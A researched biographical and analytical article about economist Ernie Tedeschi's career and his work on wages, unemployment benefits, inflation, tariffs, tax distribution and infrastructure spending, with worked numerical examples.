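# Ernie Tedeschi: career and economic work

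## From the Treasury to Stripe: his career

Ernie Tedeschi is an American economist who works on the labour market, inflation and federal tax and trade policy. He leads economic research at Stripe, which processes payments for businesses. He worked at the US Treasury and at Evercore ISI, an investment-research firm, before joining the White House Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), which gives the president economic analysis. He was the CEA's chief economist until March 2024. Before moving to Stripe, he was director of economics at the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre that estimates the effects of federal economic proposals.

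Tedeschi (2025) announced on Bluesky on 17 November 2025 that he was starting that day as Stripe's chief economist. Stripe's *Economists on AI*, the page for a 2026 conference session he hosted, lists him as head of economic insights and research, and he introduced himself to the audience that way. Economic Insights & Research is a team at Stripe, so both titles probably describe the same job. The fullest recent biography, Equitable Growth's *Ernie Tedeschi*, lists him as a nonresident senior fellow at Yale's Budget Lab and its former director of economics. Older university biographies, including Psaros Center's *Ernie Tedeschi* at Georgetown and Drexel University's *Ernie Tedeschi*, still list him as the Budget Lab's director of economics.

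### Education and the Treasury

Tedeschi took a BA in public policy and economics at Stanford University and a master of public policy at the University of California, Berkeley. *Ernie Tedeschi*, a profile on the financial-data site Zonebourse, dates the degrees to 2002 and 2007. A master of public policy is a professional degree that teaches students enough economics and statistics to evaluate government programmes, and most graduates go on to work in or around government. Equitable Growth, Georgetown and Drexel list no doctorate for him.

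The dates of his early jobs also come from Zonebourse, a directory that is weaker evidence than an employer's own record. It lists him as a senior associate at the Pew Charitable Trusts, a nonprofit that does policy research, until the end of 2011, and as a senior adviser and economist at the Treasury until November 2013. It gives no start date for the Treasury job. The university biographies and Equitable Growth describe him only as "an economist at the U.S. Department of the Treasury" and don't specify his office or duties.

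Economists work in several parts of the Treasury. The general-purpose group is the Office of Economic Policy, which analyses current and expected developments in the US and world economies and helps set the department's policies, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Assistant Secretary for Economic Policy*. Janice Eberly, a finance professor on leave from Northwestern University, ran the office for two years in the aftermath of the financial crisis. Brennan (2013), in *Jan Eberly is back*, put her team at 30 economists, who advised on employment, healthcare, housing and education. It is unclear whether Tedeschi belonged to that team. Treasury economists write mainly for people inside the department, and much of their work is never made public.

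### Evercore ISI

Tedeschi went from the Treasury to Wall Street, where he joined International Strategy & Investment Group (ISI), a broker that specialised in research on subjects from economics and tax policy to machinery and banks. Ed Hyman and Nancy Lazar had founded ISI in 1991. The investment bank Evercore bought it in 2014, and the research business became Evercore ISI. Zonebourse lists Tedeschi at ISI from 2013 to 2015 and at Evercore from 2013 to 2021, which looks like one continuous job at a firm that changed owners. He rose to managing director and head of fiscal analysis.

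The clients of such a firm are mostly institutional investors: pension funds, asset managers and hedge funds. They want to know how a tax bill or spending deal will affect growth, inflation and interest rates, preferably before the rest of the market does. A fiscal analyst therefore forecasts both what Congress will pass and its economic effects. Although this work is done quickly and for paying clients, Tedeschi made some of his research from these years public, including studies of wages and unemployment benefits.

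### The Council of Economic Advisers

Tedeschi left Evercore in March 2021, according to Zonebourse. By the end of that year he was one of 14 senior economists at the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), covering macroeconomics, according to the staff list in its *Report to the President on the Activities of the Council* (2022). He became chief economist in 2022 or 2023, and the CEA's report on 2023 lists him in that role in the front office (CEA, 2024). He left the CEA in March 2024.

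Tedeschi was chief economist of the Council of Economic Advisers, a staff position that ranks below the council's three members and requires no Senate vote. Congress created the council in the Employment Act of 1946. Under the U.S. Code, the president appoints the chair with the Senate's consent and the other two members without it. Tedeschi's title is easy to confuse with the chair's, because the council also described Cecilia Rouse, its chair at the time, as President Biden's chief economist.

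The job's duties depend a good deal on who holds it. Casey Mulligan, a University of Chicago professor, held it in 2018 and 2019, under President Trump. *A Brief Summary of Activities* (Mulligan, 2019) lists his main duties as preparing public reports, supervising the senior economists and dealing with other groups in the White House and the agencies. He spent most of his time on the reports. He edited 12 reports or report chapters himself and checked the headline calculations in all the others that the council released that year. Tedeschi may have divided his time differently, but a chief economist who works this way is part research director and part editor, and his contribution to the council's output is hard to separate from everyone else's.

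The council is small. Martha Gimbel, a former senior adviser there, put its staff at 30 to 40 people in a 2024 Statecraft interview, *How to Wrangle the President's Economists*. She said the council supplies analysis, while the National Economic Council, another White House office, runs the process for making and carrying out the administration's decisions. The CEA is legally required to do little beyond producing an annual economic report, but it also writes frequent memos for the president, the vice president and senior staff. Together with the Treasury and the Office of Management and Budget, it produces the economic forecasts behind the president's budget.

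The council also sees the most important economic statistics before the public does. Gimbel said the numbers arrive between noon and 2 p.m. on the day before a jobs report. A few people then argue over what the figures mean and write the president a memo on what he needs to know. They may not discuss the data outside a very small group, even with the speechwriters, until the report is published the next morning.

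Tedeschi took an unusual route to the chief economist's job, coming from an investment-research firm with a master's degree in public policy. According to Gimbel, the CEA's senior economists generally have doctorates and come on leave from universities or from elsewhere in government. Brian Wheaton, whom the White House lists as chief economist in 2026, is an assistant professor on leave from the University of California, Los Angeles. No rule prevented Tedeschi's appointment. Even the council's three members, who by law must be exceptionally qualified by "training, experience, and attainments", do not need a doctorate in economics. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council while Tedeschi was chief economist, took his first degree at the Manhattan School of Music, though he later earned a doctorate at Columbia.

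### The Budget Lab at Yale

Natasha Sarin, Danny Yagan and Gimbel, who had all worked on economic policy in the Biden administration, founded the Budget Lab at Yale Law School in April 2024. Gimbel had been a senior adviser at the CEA in 2021, when Tedeschi was a senior economist there. Tedeschi joined the Budget Lab at about the time it launched. On 17 October 2025, his last full-time day, he wrote that he had spent 18 months with the team.

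A budget lab does for the public some of what the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) does for Congress. It estimates how much a proposal, such as a tax cut or a tariff, would cost or raise, how it would affect the economy, and which households would gain or lose. The CBO usually looks ten years ahead. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Doing the math on federal policy*, the Budget Lab's founders wanted a longer view because spending on children, for instance, can look like only a cost over ten years but quite different over thirty. They also wanted to count effects that do not show up in a budget. A study of paid family leave was to examine whether it lowers deaths among newborns and mothers.

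The lab publishes its methods and code, so other economists can check how it reached its estimates. It has no official role in lawmaking, and its influence depends largely on whether journalists and policymakers trust and use its work. Gimbel told the magazine that the lab does not try to push voters or politicians toward a particular policy. The Pinpoint Policy Institute's *Partisan by Design* disputes the lab's neutrality, citing the number of staff, including Tedeschi, who served in the Obama and Biden administrations.

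The lab worked at a pace closer to Wall Street's than to a university's. An academic economist might spend years on a single paper, but the lab had to publish its tariff estimates within days, and it revised them as the policy changed. In July 2025 alone, Tedeschi announced seven updates to the estimates on Bluesky, each prompted by a new rate, letter or trade deal from the Trump administration.

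### Stripe

He started at Stripe one month after leaving the lab. Businesses use the company's software to accept payments, and Sacra's *Stripe* puts the 2025 total at $1.9 trillion, up 34% from the year before. Because every payment leaves a record, an economist at the company can track the revenue of many firms almost as it comes in, while government statistics on the same firms may take weeks or months to appear.

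According to a Stripe job advertisement, *Data Scientist, Economic Insights & Research*, the team uses these records to produce research that informs the company's product and business decisions and contributes to public debate about the economy. Unlike the Budget Lab's work, this research relies on private data, so outsiders cannot easily repeat a calculation, and it comes from a company with a commercial interest in how its customers appear to be doing. Tedeschi (2026) also cautioned in *Introducing the Stripe AI Index* that companies can earn revenue outside Stripe, so Stripe's index of AI businesses cannot replace audited accounts.

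That post appeared on 19 November 2026 in Stripe Economics, a newsletter where he publishes under his own name. Traders Union's *Economic Policy and Fiscal Analysis by Ernie Tedeschi*, a running digest of his commentary, mentions the newsletter's first post in March 2026.

### Public commentary and the monthly jobs report

Tedeschi has long commented publicly on the economy while holding other jobs. A month after he left the White House, he explained the latest employment figures on NPR in *White House economist on the latest jobs report and where we stand* (2024). In October 2025 he wrote a Bloomberg Opinion column about three popular economic stories that he considered only partly true. He has been a visiting fellow at Georgetown's Psaros Center for Financial Markets and Policy. Reletter's *Briefing Book* lists him among the writers of a newsletter by former government economists. Several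 of the others, including Gopi Shah Goda, Kevin Rinz and Jeffery Zhang, were senior economists at the CEA with him in 2021.

Tedeschi most regularly publishes short posts on new data, often within minutes of its release. Three days after he joined Stripe, he summed up the September 2025 jobs report in two lines. Employers had added 119,000 jobs that month and an average of 62,000 a month over three months, revisions had taken 33,000 off the previous two months, and unemployment stood at 4.4%. The three-month average is there because a single month's figure is noisy. *The Employment Situation in January* (2023), which the Council of Economic Advisers published under its own name while Tedeschi worked at the White House, gave the same reason for preferring the average.

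He has also defended the statistics themselves. In September 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics said it expected to lower its job count for March 2025 by 911,000. Tedeschi pointed out that this was 0.6% of the total. He called the recent revisions large "but hardly unprecedented" and added that the employer survey, smoothed over the business cycle, had become more accurate.

In a jobs report, the number of jobs added comes from a survey of employers, and the unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly survey of US households that the Census Bureau conducts for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Interviewers ask whether each adult in the household worked during a particular week and, if not, whether they were available for work and had looked for it in the past four weeks. Someone who has no job and has not looked for one usually counts as outside the labour force.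 The unemployment rate excludes these people, so economists also use the employment-population ratio, the share of a group's members who have a job.

Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 80 have jobs, 5 are looking for work and 15 are doing neither. The labour force is 85, so the unemployment rate is 5 out of 85, or 5.9%. The employment-population ratio is 80 out of 100, or 80%. If three of the five job-seekers stop looking, the unemployment rate drops to 2 out of 82, or 2.4%, although nobody has found work. The employment-population ratio stays at 80%.

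The ratio can also mislead, because it falls when more people retire or stay in education. Economists therefore often restrict it to people aged 25 to 54 or adjust it for the age of the population, as the Council of Economic Advisers did for a range of labour-market indicators in July 2023. With either adjustment, the ratio is useful for judging whether a benefit, a recession or a new technology is keeping people out of work, because the population it covers includes those who have stopped looking.

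## Wages, unemployment benefits and inflation: work at Evercore ISI and the White House

### The effective minimum wage

By 2019 the federal minimum wage had been $7.25 an hour for ten years. But 29 states and more than 40 cities and counties had higher minimums, so most minimum-wage workers earned more than the federal rate. In a New York Times article that year, Tedeschi, then at Evercore ISI, calculated the average minimum wage across federal, state and local laws, which he called the "effective minimum wage". It was $11.80 an hour, the highest ever.

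The average minimum wage covers hourly nonfarm workers who earn exactly the legal minimum where they work, weighted by their usual hours, according to *Millions of workers are paid less than the ‘average’ minimum wage*, a response from the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of minimum-wage hours pay $7.25, 35% pay $12 and 25% pay $15. The average is then $10.85 ($2.90 + $4.20 + $3.75), although nobody earns that amount and the largest group earns a third less.

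The Economic Policy Institute mainly objected that Tedeschi averaged only over workers earning the minimum wage. When a state raises its minimum, more people earn exactly that amount, so places with high minimums get more weight in his average. Suppose two states each have 100 full-time workers. In one, the minimum is $7.25 and two people earn it, and in the other, it is $15 and ten people earn it. The average over those 12 people is $13.71, but the average legal minimum over all 200 workers is about $11.13. When the institute averaged over the whole US workforce, it got $9.33.

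Tedeschi's average also leaves out people who earn slightly more than a low minimum. In Texas, which uses the federal rate, 2.7% of workers reported earning less than $7.50 an hour, but 11% earned less than $10. The institute estimated that a federal minimum of $11.80 would directly raise pay for 18.6 million people, or 12.8% of wage earners. Both averages are correct, but they measure different things, and press reports sometimes confused them. The Daily Herald (2020) described $11.80 as the average for an hour of work "subject to a minimum wage", which would include most hourly work.

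Tedeschi also estimated how the increases had affected wage growth. In *Minimum wage hikes fuel higher pay growth for those at the bottom*, Horsley (2020) reported his finding that workers in the bottom third had received raises of about 4.1% in each of the previous two years, compared with 3.6% for the top third. Without the minimum wage increases, he estimated, the bottom third would have averaged 3.3%, less than the top third. This is a stronger claim than the $11.80 average because it depends on an estimate of what employers would have paid under different laws. David Neumark, an economist at the University of California, Irvine, objected that a higher minimum helps only workers who keep their jobs and hours, though he accepted that the damage was probably smaller when unemployment was as low as it was then (3.5%). Data on wage growth among people with jobs can't resolve this objection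 because they exclude anyone who lost a job.

### The $600 unemployment supplement

In March 2020 Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits until the end of July. State benefits usually replace 40% to 45% of a worker's earnings. State agencies could not calculate a separate top-up for each person, so Congress chose a flat sum that, together with regular benefits, would roughly match the median weekly wage of about $1,000. Many lower-paid workers therefore received more in benefits than they had earned. Dollars & Sense's *"Common Sense" Without Evidence Is Nonsense* (2020) cites an estimate by University of Chicago economists that this was true of 76% of people who received the supplement and full state benefits.

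Republicans in Congress argued that the payments kept people from going back to work. Tedeschi tested this in July 2020 with the CPS, which surveys the same households for several months and so shows when people leave or start jobs. He compared workers by their replacement rate, the ratio of benefits to previous wages. If the critics were right, people with higher rates should have been more likely to leave a job or less likely to take one. *Studies Show $600 Weekly Enhanced Unemployment Benefit Has Not Slowed Labor Market*, a brief from the Joint Economic Committee's Democratic vice chair, reports that he found "no evidence of any effect on labor market flows" in May and June after controlling for demographic differences. Four other research teams cited in the brief, using data such as timesheets and online job applications, also found no sign that the benefits were holding back employment.

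Tedeschi published this in a Twitter thread, not a formal paper, and it covered only two months. He also found that about 70% of the recipients who returned to work in June had been making more on benefits than in their old jobs. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if roughly 70% of all recipients were making more on benefits, about 70% of those returning would be too, even if benefits had no influence on anyone. The figure makes a large effect unlikely but is consistent with a small one.

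An unemployed worker might give up $1,000 a week in benefits for a job paying $800 a week, mainly because the job is likely to last longer. The San Francisco Fed's *Did the $600 Unemployment Supplement Discourage Work?* uses these figures for a high-school graduate and calculates that the worker would need another $250 a week in benefits before considering turning the job down.

In later research from the same bank, *UI Generosity and Job Acceptance* (2024), Petrosky-Nadeau and Valletta also followed people through the monthly CPS and estimated the benefits each would have received, but they found that the supplement had "moderate disincentive effects" on job finding. Tedeschi's result therefore looks too favourable to the policy, though the later estimate is still far too small to support the claim that the supplement stopped most recipients from going back to work.

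He had acknowledged that such benefits could do harm, writing "I'd expect an effect" from a permanent supplement in a normal economy at full employment. The labour market of 2021 was closer to those conditions, and some states ended federal benefits early because employers could not find workers. Raymond Kluender of Harvard Business School, who studied the cut-offs with colleagues, said in Harvard Magazine's *Why Aid Cuts Didn't End Worker Shortages* that benefits had allowed some people to stay unemployed. But he doubted they were the main cause of the shortages and suspected childcare was a bigger obstacle.

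The supplement also gave unemployed people money to spend, which supported other people's jobs. Tedeschi estimated that cutting it to $300 would shrink the economy by 1% by the end of 2020 and cost 800,000 jobs, according to CNN's *Cutting the $600 unemployment benefit could hurt the recovery, economists say* (2020). Moody's Analytics estimated that a cut to $200 would cost nearly a million jobs. Tedeschi's estimate, scaled to a cut of that size, would be similar, at about 1.07 million. The Economic Policy Institute's *Cutting UI benefits by $400 per week will significantly harm U.S. families* put the loss from the same cut at 3.4 million jobs, but over a full year.

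Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, told CNN that the benefits would do more harm than good once the economy improved. Tedeschi's own caveat was similar, and the two differed mainly over how soon the change would come.

### Inflation: the posts he signed

Tedeschi moved to the CEA in 2021. The CEA publishes only some of its work with bylines, and his name is on three posts about inflation from that year.

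The first, *Pandemic Prices* (Bernstein and Tedeschi, 2021), predicted that inflation would "rise modestly" over the next several months and then fade. It gave three temporary causes. One was that prices had dropped 0.5% between February and April 2020, so comparing prices with that spring's would make inflation look higher a year later. Even if prices rose at a normal pace of 2% a year, the annual rate would go from 1.4% in February 2021 to 2.3% in April and May. The other two were disrupted supply chains and pent-up demand for services such as restaurants and travel.

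In July, Rouse, Zhang and Tedeschi (2021) compared the current inflation with six earlier bouts since the Second World War in *Historical Parallels to Today's Inflationary Episode*, and judged the first, from 1946 to 1948, the closest match. Then, too, households had built up savings, and factories could not immediately supply the cars and appliances people wanted. Inflation passed 20% in 1947, but the episode ended after about two years. They considered the 1970s a poorer match because oil shocks had driven prices then. They acknowledged that the lifting of wartime price controls, which had no equivalent in the pandemic, had caused part of the post-war surge. The third post, *Housing Prices and Inflation* (Bernstein, Tedeschi and Robinson, 2021), discussed the record 18.6% rise in house prices over the previous year.

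The April forecast badly underestimated consumer price inflation, which reached 9.1% in June 2022. The July comparison held up better, because inflation was down to 3.2% two years after the post appeared, without the mild recession that had followed the post-war episode. Tedeschi told NPR in 2024 that he would have anticipated inflation better if he had "appreciated the power of the supply side" in 2021. He and Bernstein had named car parts, computer chips and shipping costs as risks in April of that year, but wrongly expected those problems to be small and short.

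### Labour supply: a post he defended

Tedeschi's contributions are harder to identify from 2022 on. The CEA's main 2023 posts on workers and inflation have no bylines, and their text does not show what part he played in them. Several people work on the CEA's drafts. Martha Gimbel told Statecraft that a senior economist may write a memo, then revise it after colleagues point out gaps and missing papers.

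He did publicly defend one of them, the Council of Economic Advisers' *The Labor Supply Rebound from the Pandemic* (2023). It found that most of the "missing workers" were back. They had supposedly left the labour force for good because of long Covid, savings or a changed attitude to work. Among people aged 25 to 54, 83.1% were working or looking for work, against 83.0% in February 2020. The share of all adults was still 0.7 points lower, but the council attributed most of that to an ageing population, and the share was slightly higher than the Congressional Budget Office had projected before the pandemic. Immigration had also recovered.

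Tedeschi told Axios in *White House economists* (2023) that strong labour markets draw people back into work and that "the 'missing worker' story doesn't quite apply anymore". This mattered for inflation because wage pressure can ease without layoffs when more people want jobs and employers can fill their vacancies.

### Why inflation fell: the CEA's explanation

Economists had long expected that bringing inflation down would require higher unemployment. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Chain Reaction* (2023) pointed out in August that inflation had dropped 5.9 percentage points from its peak while unemployment had fallen from 3.6% to 3.5%. Some economists called this "immaculate disinflation". The council thought the recovery of supply chains was a more ordinary explanation, and in November it published a model to measure how much that recovery had contributed.

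The Council of Economic Advisers' *Disinflation Explanation* (2023) started from a 2015 equation by Janet Yellen, then chair of the Federal Reserve. Yellen's equation relates inflation to its own recent past, long-run expectations, import prices and slack in the labour market. Slack here is the gap between the unemployment rate and the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of its normal level. This version left most of the high inflation of 2021 to 2023 unexplained. The council then added an index of supply-chain pressure from the New York Fed, along with terms that multiply the index by slack. Leaving out the terms for recent changes, and treating low slack as "tightness", the new part looks like this:

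inflation above normal = (a × tightness) + (b × supply pressure) + (c × tightness × supply pressure)

The last term is the interaction between tightness and supply pressure. A shortage of cars raises prices more when many people have the money to buy one. Suppose tightness is 1, supply pressure is 2, and a, b and c are each 0.5. Tightness then adds 0.5 points to inflation, supply pressure adds 1 point and the interaction adds another 1, for a total of 2.5. If supply pressure falls to zero and the labour market stays tight, inflation drops by 2 points, half from supply alone and half from the interaction. The tightness term contributes nothing to the drop, although half of the drop was possible only because demand had been strong.

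The council's preferred measure of inflation, which excludes food and energy, had fallen from 5.6% in February 2022 to 3.5% in October 2023. Supply chains, alone or through their interaction with slack, explained more than 80% of the fall since 2022. That figure includes the whole interaction, which the council deliberately did not divide between supply and demand. Slack alone explained little, since unemployment had barely changed. The result also depends on the measure of slack. When the council used job vacancies per unemployed person, more of the effect came from the interaction, and slack alone explained more of the high inflation in 2022 and 2023.

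In December the Council of Economic Advisers' *Disinflation Explanation Part 2* (2023) broke the decline down by type of product. Goods accounted for 1.8 points of a 2.6-point fall in core consumer price inflation, though they make up about a quarter of the core index. This fits the supply-chain explanation, but goods inflation would also slow if shoppers shifted their spending back to services.

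### The case for the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates since March 2022. Semafor's *U.S. economy floats toward a soft landing* (2023) described economists as split between the administration's account and that of Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, who credited the rate rises with keeping expectations of future inflation in check. If supply chains explained most of the fall in inflation, the Fed could cut rates with less risk.

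In *Does the Fed Deserve Credit for the Disinflation?*, Frankel (2023) accepted that supply had improved but still credited the Fed. Better supply allows lower inflation, faster growth or some of both. He argued that without higher rates, demand would have kept overheating and inflation would have stayed high. The CEA's model can't easily be used to test this argument, because it takes expectations as an input and does not estimate what they would have been if the Fed had not raised rates. In *Inflation's Almost Roundtrip*, a speech he gave as CEA chair after Tedeschi had left, Bernstein (2024) presented the same model but also credited "a credible, independent Fed" for steady expectations.

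*Yes, Demand Can Explain Most American Disinflation*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, went further. Growth in total spending is roughly the sum of inflation and growth in real output. Between the second quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2023, annual growth in spending slowed from 9.6% to 6.3%, while real growth rose from 1.9% to 2.9%, so slower spending accounts for 3.3 points of a 4.3-point fall in inflation, or about three quarters. But the calculation rests on an accounting identity and does not show why spending slowed. If cars become cheaper to make and people buy about the same number, spending on cars falls too, and this method would count that as weaker demand.

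Research at the New York Fed supports the CEA's emphasis on the interaction. In *Deciphering the Disinflation Process*, Heise and Sahin (2024) found that supply-chain pressure and a tight labour market amplified each other as inflation rose, and that the same mechanism sped up its fall. But they did not expect supply shocks to explain the whole episode. Government payments during the pandemic had raised demand, which may have caused some of the shortages.

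## Tariffs, taxes and infrastructure: work at the Yale Budget Lab

### How the lab turned tariffs into household costs

In 2025 Tedeschi often presented the Budget Lab's tariff estimates to the press, though they were the work of a team.

Importers pay a tariff when goods enter the country. The rates vary by country and product and come with many exemptions, so the lab first had to combine them into an effective tariff rate, which is tariff revenue as a share of the value of imports. In a made-up example, Americans buy $100 of goods from China at a 40% tariff and $100 from Vietnam at a 10% tariff. The revenue is $50 on $200 of imports, so the effective rate is 25%.

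This assumes that buyers keep the same suppliers. If they move $60 of their purchases from China to Vietnam, the revenue falls to $32 ($16 from each country) and the effective rate to 16%. The lab therefore made one set of estimates that assumes no switching and another that accounts for it. The lower rate understates the burden, because a firm that moves to a more expensive Vietnamese supplier avoids the tariff on Chinese goods but still pays more than it used to.

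The next step is to estimate how much tariffs raise prices. Suppose imports account for 11% of consumer spending, including foreign parts in American goods, and the effective tariff rate rises by 15 percentage points. If sellers add the full dollar amount of the tariff to their prices, consumer prices rise by about 1.65% (11% of 15). Multiplying that percentage by an average household's budget gives the household's loss in dollars.

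In July 2025, after Trump had sent letters threatening many countries with higher rates, the lab put the effective tariff rate at 17.6%. According to Quartz, the lab estimated that consumer prices would rise 1.7%, at a cost of $2,300 per household, before buyers shifted their purchases in response. Once imports had adjusted, the price increase would be 1.5% and the cost $1,900 per household. The estimates assumed the July rates would stay in place and were not forecasts for 2025.

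They are also averages, which high-spending households pull up. Poorer households lose fewer dollars but usually a larger share of their income, because they spend more of what they earn. Tedeschi called tariffs "a regressive tax, especially in the short-run" and noted that these tariffs fell heavily on clothing and textiles. He told Money that in a trade war "there's no place to run, no place to hide". The article cited a later lab estimate of $1,700 per household.

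### What happened to the tariffs, and to prices

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that Trump could not use emergency powers to impose his broadest tariffs. The average tariff rate fell from nearly 10% in January to about 6.7%, according to Equitable Growth's *The costs of the Trump administration's tariffs diverge for countries and industries* (2026). Trump replaced the tariffs with a temporary 10% levy. When it expired on 24 July, he introduced duties of 10% or 12.5% on imports from about 60 economies, according to The Straits Times' *Trump wants more tariffs. How are they affecting the US economy?* (2026). Tax Policy Center's *Uncertainty Likely To Continue After New Section 301 Tariffs* estimated that the new duties would raise $581 billion over the budget forecast period, about half as much as the emergency tariffs would have raised.

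The lab lowered its estimates as tariffs fell, then raised them partway back as tariffs rose again. In August it estimated that tariffs would cost each household more than $1,000 a year, including about $30 from new tariffs on Canada, according to ABC News' *Tariffs will cost US households over $1,000 a year* (2026). By November Martha Gimbel, the lab's executive director, was citing an 11% tariff rate and a cost of about $1,100, according to Tiarsmith's *Trump Trade Adviser Says 'We Are Quadrupling Down On Tariffs'* (2026). Tedeschi had left the staff by then. On 25 November the administration proposed more duties on China, the European Union and 12 other trading partners. These could cover about three-fifths of US imports but probably won't take effect until February or March 2027, according to Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026).

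Actual prices are the best check on the 2025 estimates. In an early check of its own, the lab found that by June 2025 sellers had passed on 61% to 80% of the new duties in the prices of core goods (goods other than food and energy), according to Connect Money's *2025 Tariffs Driving Consumer Prices Higher, Adding $88B in Revenues*.

Three Federal Reserve economists, Minton, Ray and Somale (2026), used eight more months of data in *Detecting Tariff Effects on Consumer Prices in Real Time*. For 59 categories of goods, they calculated how much prices would rise if sellers passed on every dollar of the tariffs, then tested whether prices had risen more in the categories with more exposure. Seven months after a tariff change, the differences were as large as full pass-through would produce. By February 2026, the tariffs had raised core goods prices by 3.1% and core consumer prices overall, which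 include services, by 0.8%.

This method compares goods with one another, so it misses any effect that tariffs have on all of them at once. When the economists dropped their control for price movements common to all goods, the effect on core prices peaked at only 0.4%. Tariffs may have held prices down by leaving people with less to spend on goods in general, but something unrelated, such as oil prices, may also have been responsible. The economists called this result tentative.

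The main estimate of 0.8% is about half of the lab's 1.7%, but importers were also paying much less than the July rates. The effective rate had risen from about 2.5% before Trump's second term to nearly 10%, about half the 15-point increase in the lab's estimate. Halving the lab's 1.7% to match gives 0.85%. The comparison is rough because the two studies use different price measures, but it suggests that the lab was about right on how much tariffs raise prices, and that its household figure was too high mainly because the rates in the July letters never fully applied. Trump later agreed to lower rates with several countries, and many goods from Canada and Mexico were exempt under their trade agreement with the United States.

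Some estimates of pass-through look much lower. Cavallo, Llamas and Vazquez (2025), in *Tracking the Short-Run Price Impact of U.S. Tariffs*, matched daily prices at large American retailers to the tariffs on each product and put pass-through at 24%. Minton and colleagues pointed out that much of the gap comes from different definitions. Tariffed goods sell in shops for an average of 2.7 times their price at the border. If a lamp costs $10 at the border and $27 in the shop, a 20% tariff adds $2 to the shop's cost. If the shop raises its price by the same $2, the retail price goes up 7.4%. That is 100% pass-through under the Fed economists' definition, but 37% under the retail study's, because 7.4% is 37% of the 20% tariff. Under the Fed economists' definition, the retail study's estimate of 24% becomes about 65%.

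### Who pays for a borrowed tax cut

A distributional analysis estimates how much households at each income level gain or lose from a policy. For a tariff, the main difficulty is working out who pays it. A tax cut funded by borrowing is harder to analyze because the households that gain are easy to identify, but nobody has yet decided who will repay the debt. Many analyses count only the gains, so almost every household appears to benefit.

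In October 2025, Tedeschi's last month on its staff, the lab set out a method that includes the cost of government borrowing. It assumes that the government will eventually cover the borrowing by raising taxes and cutting spending, and it divides the cost among households in proportion to the taxes they already pay and the spending they already benefit from.

Suppose the government borrows $200 for a tax cut that gives $20 to a poorer household and $180 to a richer one. The poorer household pays 10% of all taxes, and each household receives half of government spending. If the government later raises taxes by $100 and cuts spending by $100, the poorer household pays $10 more in taxes and loses $50 in spending, for a total of $60. The richer household pays $90 more and loses $50, for a total of $140. Leaving out interest, the poorer household ends up $40 worse off and the richer one $40 better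 off.

The obvious objection is that nobody knows who will pay. Congress might raise taxes only on the rich, cut one programme or leave the bill to people who are now children. In the example, if all the money comes from tax increases, the two households pay back what they received and both end up at zero. If it all comes from spending cuts, the net effects are minus $80 and plus $80. The mix of tax increases and spending cuts therefore affects the result as much as the design of the tax cut.

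The lab replied that ignoring the cost also requires an assumption, that nobody will ever pay it. This is a good reason to show the cost, but it doesn't establish that existing taxes and spending are the right guide to who will bear it. Results for several ways of repaying would be more informative than a single result.

In June 2025, the Budget Lab estimated that the deficits from that year's Republican tax and spending bill would raise interest rates. By 2030, the higher rates would add nearly $1,100 a year to mortgage payments and $50 to car-loan payments, according to Yale Alumni Magazine.

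In 2024, Tedeschi studied a proposal to stop taxing tips and estimated that more than a third of tipped workers already earned too little to owe federal income tax.

### Did infrastructure investment rise under Biden?

In February 2025 Jason Furman, who had chaired the CEA under President Obama, argued in Foreign Affairs that real infrastructure investment had fallen since the pandemic. This was a serious criticism of the Biden administration, which had passed a large infrastructure law in 2021. A week later Tedeschi and Eric Van Nostrand, who had been the Treasury's chief economist under Biden, replied in *Has U.S. infrastructure investment really declined?* (2025) that investment had risen. They published the reply in the newsletter Briefing Book, not as a Budget Lab study. Zachary Liscow, a Yale law professor who studies construction costs, sided with Furman.

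Both sides used the same spending data. Federal, state and local governments spent $138 billion on highways and streets in 2023, 39% more than in 2019. To find out whether they built more, economists divide spending by a price deflator, an index of construction prices. Real investment rose only if those prices rose by less than 39%.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates US GDP, has an official highway deflator that combines producer prices for road-building materials with construction workers' wages and benefits. Using this index, Tedeschi and Van Nostrand found that real highway spending had risen 11% since 2019, which implies that prices rose about 25%. A separate index from the Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that builds dams and canals, also pointed to an increase.

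Furman used the National Highway Construction Cost Index, which the Federal Highway Administration builds from the winning bids for state highway contracts. That index rose much faster than the other indexes, especially in 2023. Real highway spending ended 2023 at its second-lowest level in two decades when adjusted with this index, but at its highest since 2006 when adjusted with the BEA's.

Tedeschi and Van Nostrand suspected that the bid index gives too little weight to labour, because bids can leave out overtime and delays that add to the final wage bill. Wages had grown more slowly than material costs, so an index with too little labour in it would rise too fast. They acknowledged that the bid index might be right, but said this would mean a bigger problem with the official price and wage data.

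The case for Furman's choice is that governments buy finished roads rather than materials and labour. Suppose a contractor charges $100 for a stretch of road: $60 for materials, $30 for labour and $10 of profit. Materials and labour then go up 20%, to $108, and profit rises to $32 because few other firms are bidding. The same road now costs $140. Adjusting spending by an index of materials and wages, which rose 20%, would suggest that the government got 17% more road (1.40 divided by 1.20), even though it got the same amount.

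*Steps Toward an Improved Measure of Prices for Transportation* argues that the Bureau of Reclamation's road indices probably understate price increases because they leave out contractors' growing markups and administrative costs. Liscow's research with a co-author is consistent with this. *Comments on Measuring Infrastructure in the BEA National Accounts* (2021) cites their finding that spending per new mile of Interstate highway had risen a great deal, and argues that the BEA's measure of quantity does not fit it. But that research covers earlier decades of Interstate building, and spending per mile also rises when roads get better.

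In Econlib's *Jason Furman on Bidenomics*, Scott Sumner thought a highway-specific price index was appropriate. He suggested that prices might have jumped because construction firms can't expand quickly, and environmental reviews and labour rules slow them further, so a sudden rise in spending mostly pushes up prices. A representative of state highway officials said at a November 2025 Eno Center webinar that states have been getting fewer bidders for their projects, which fits the example of the contractor whose profit rises.

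The bid index can also overstate inflation. Alison Premo Black, chief economist of a road builders' association, told the same webinar that the infrastructure law had allowed states to take on more bridge work, new roads and wider roads, and that the greater complexity of these projects had pushed up the index. If so, some of the measured price increase came from states buying more complex projects.

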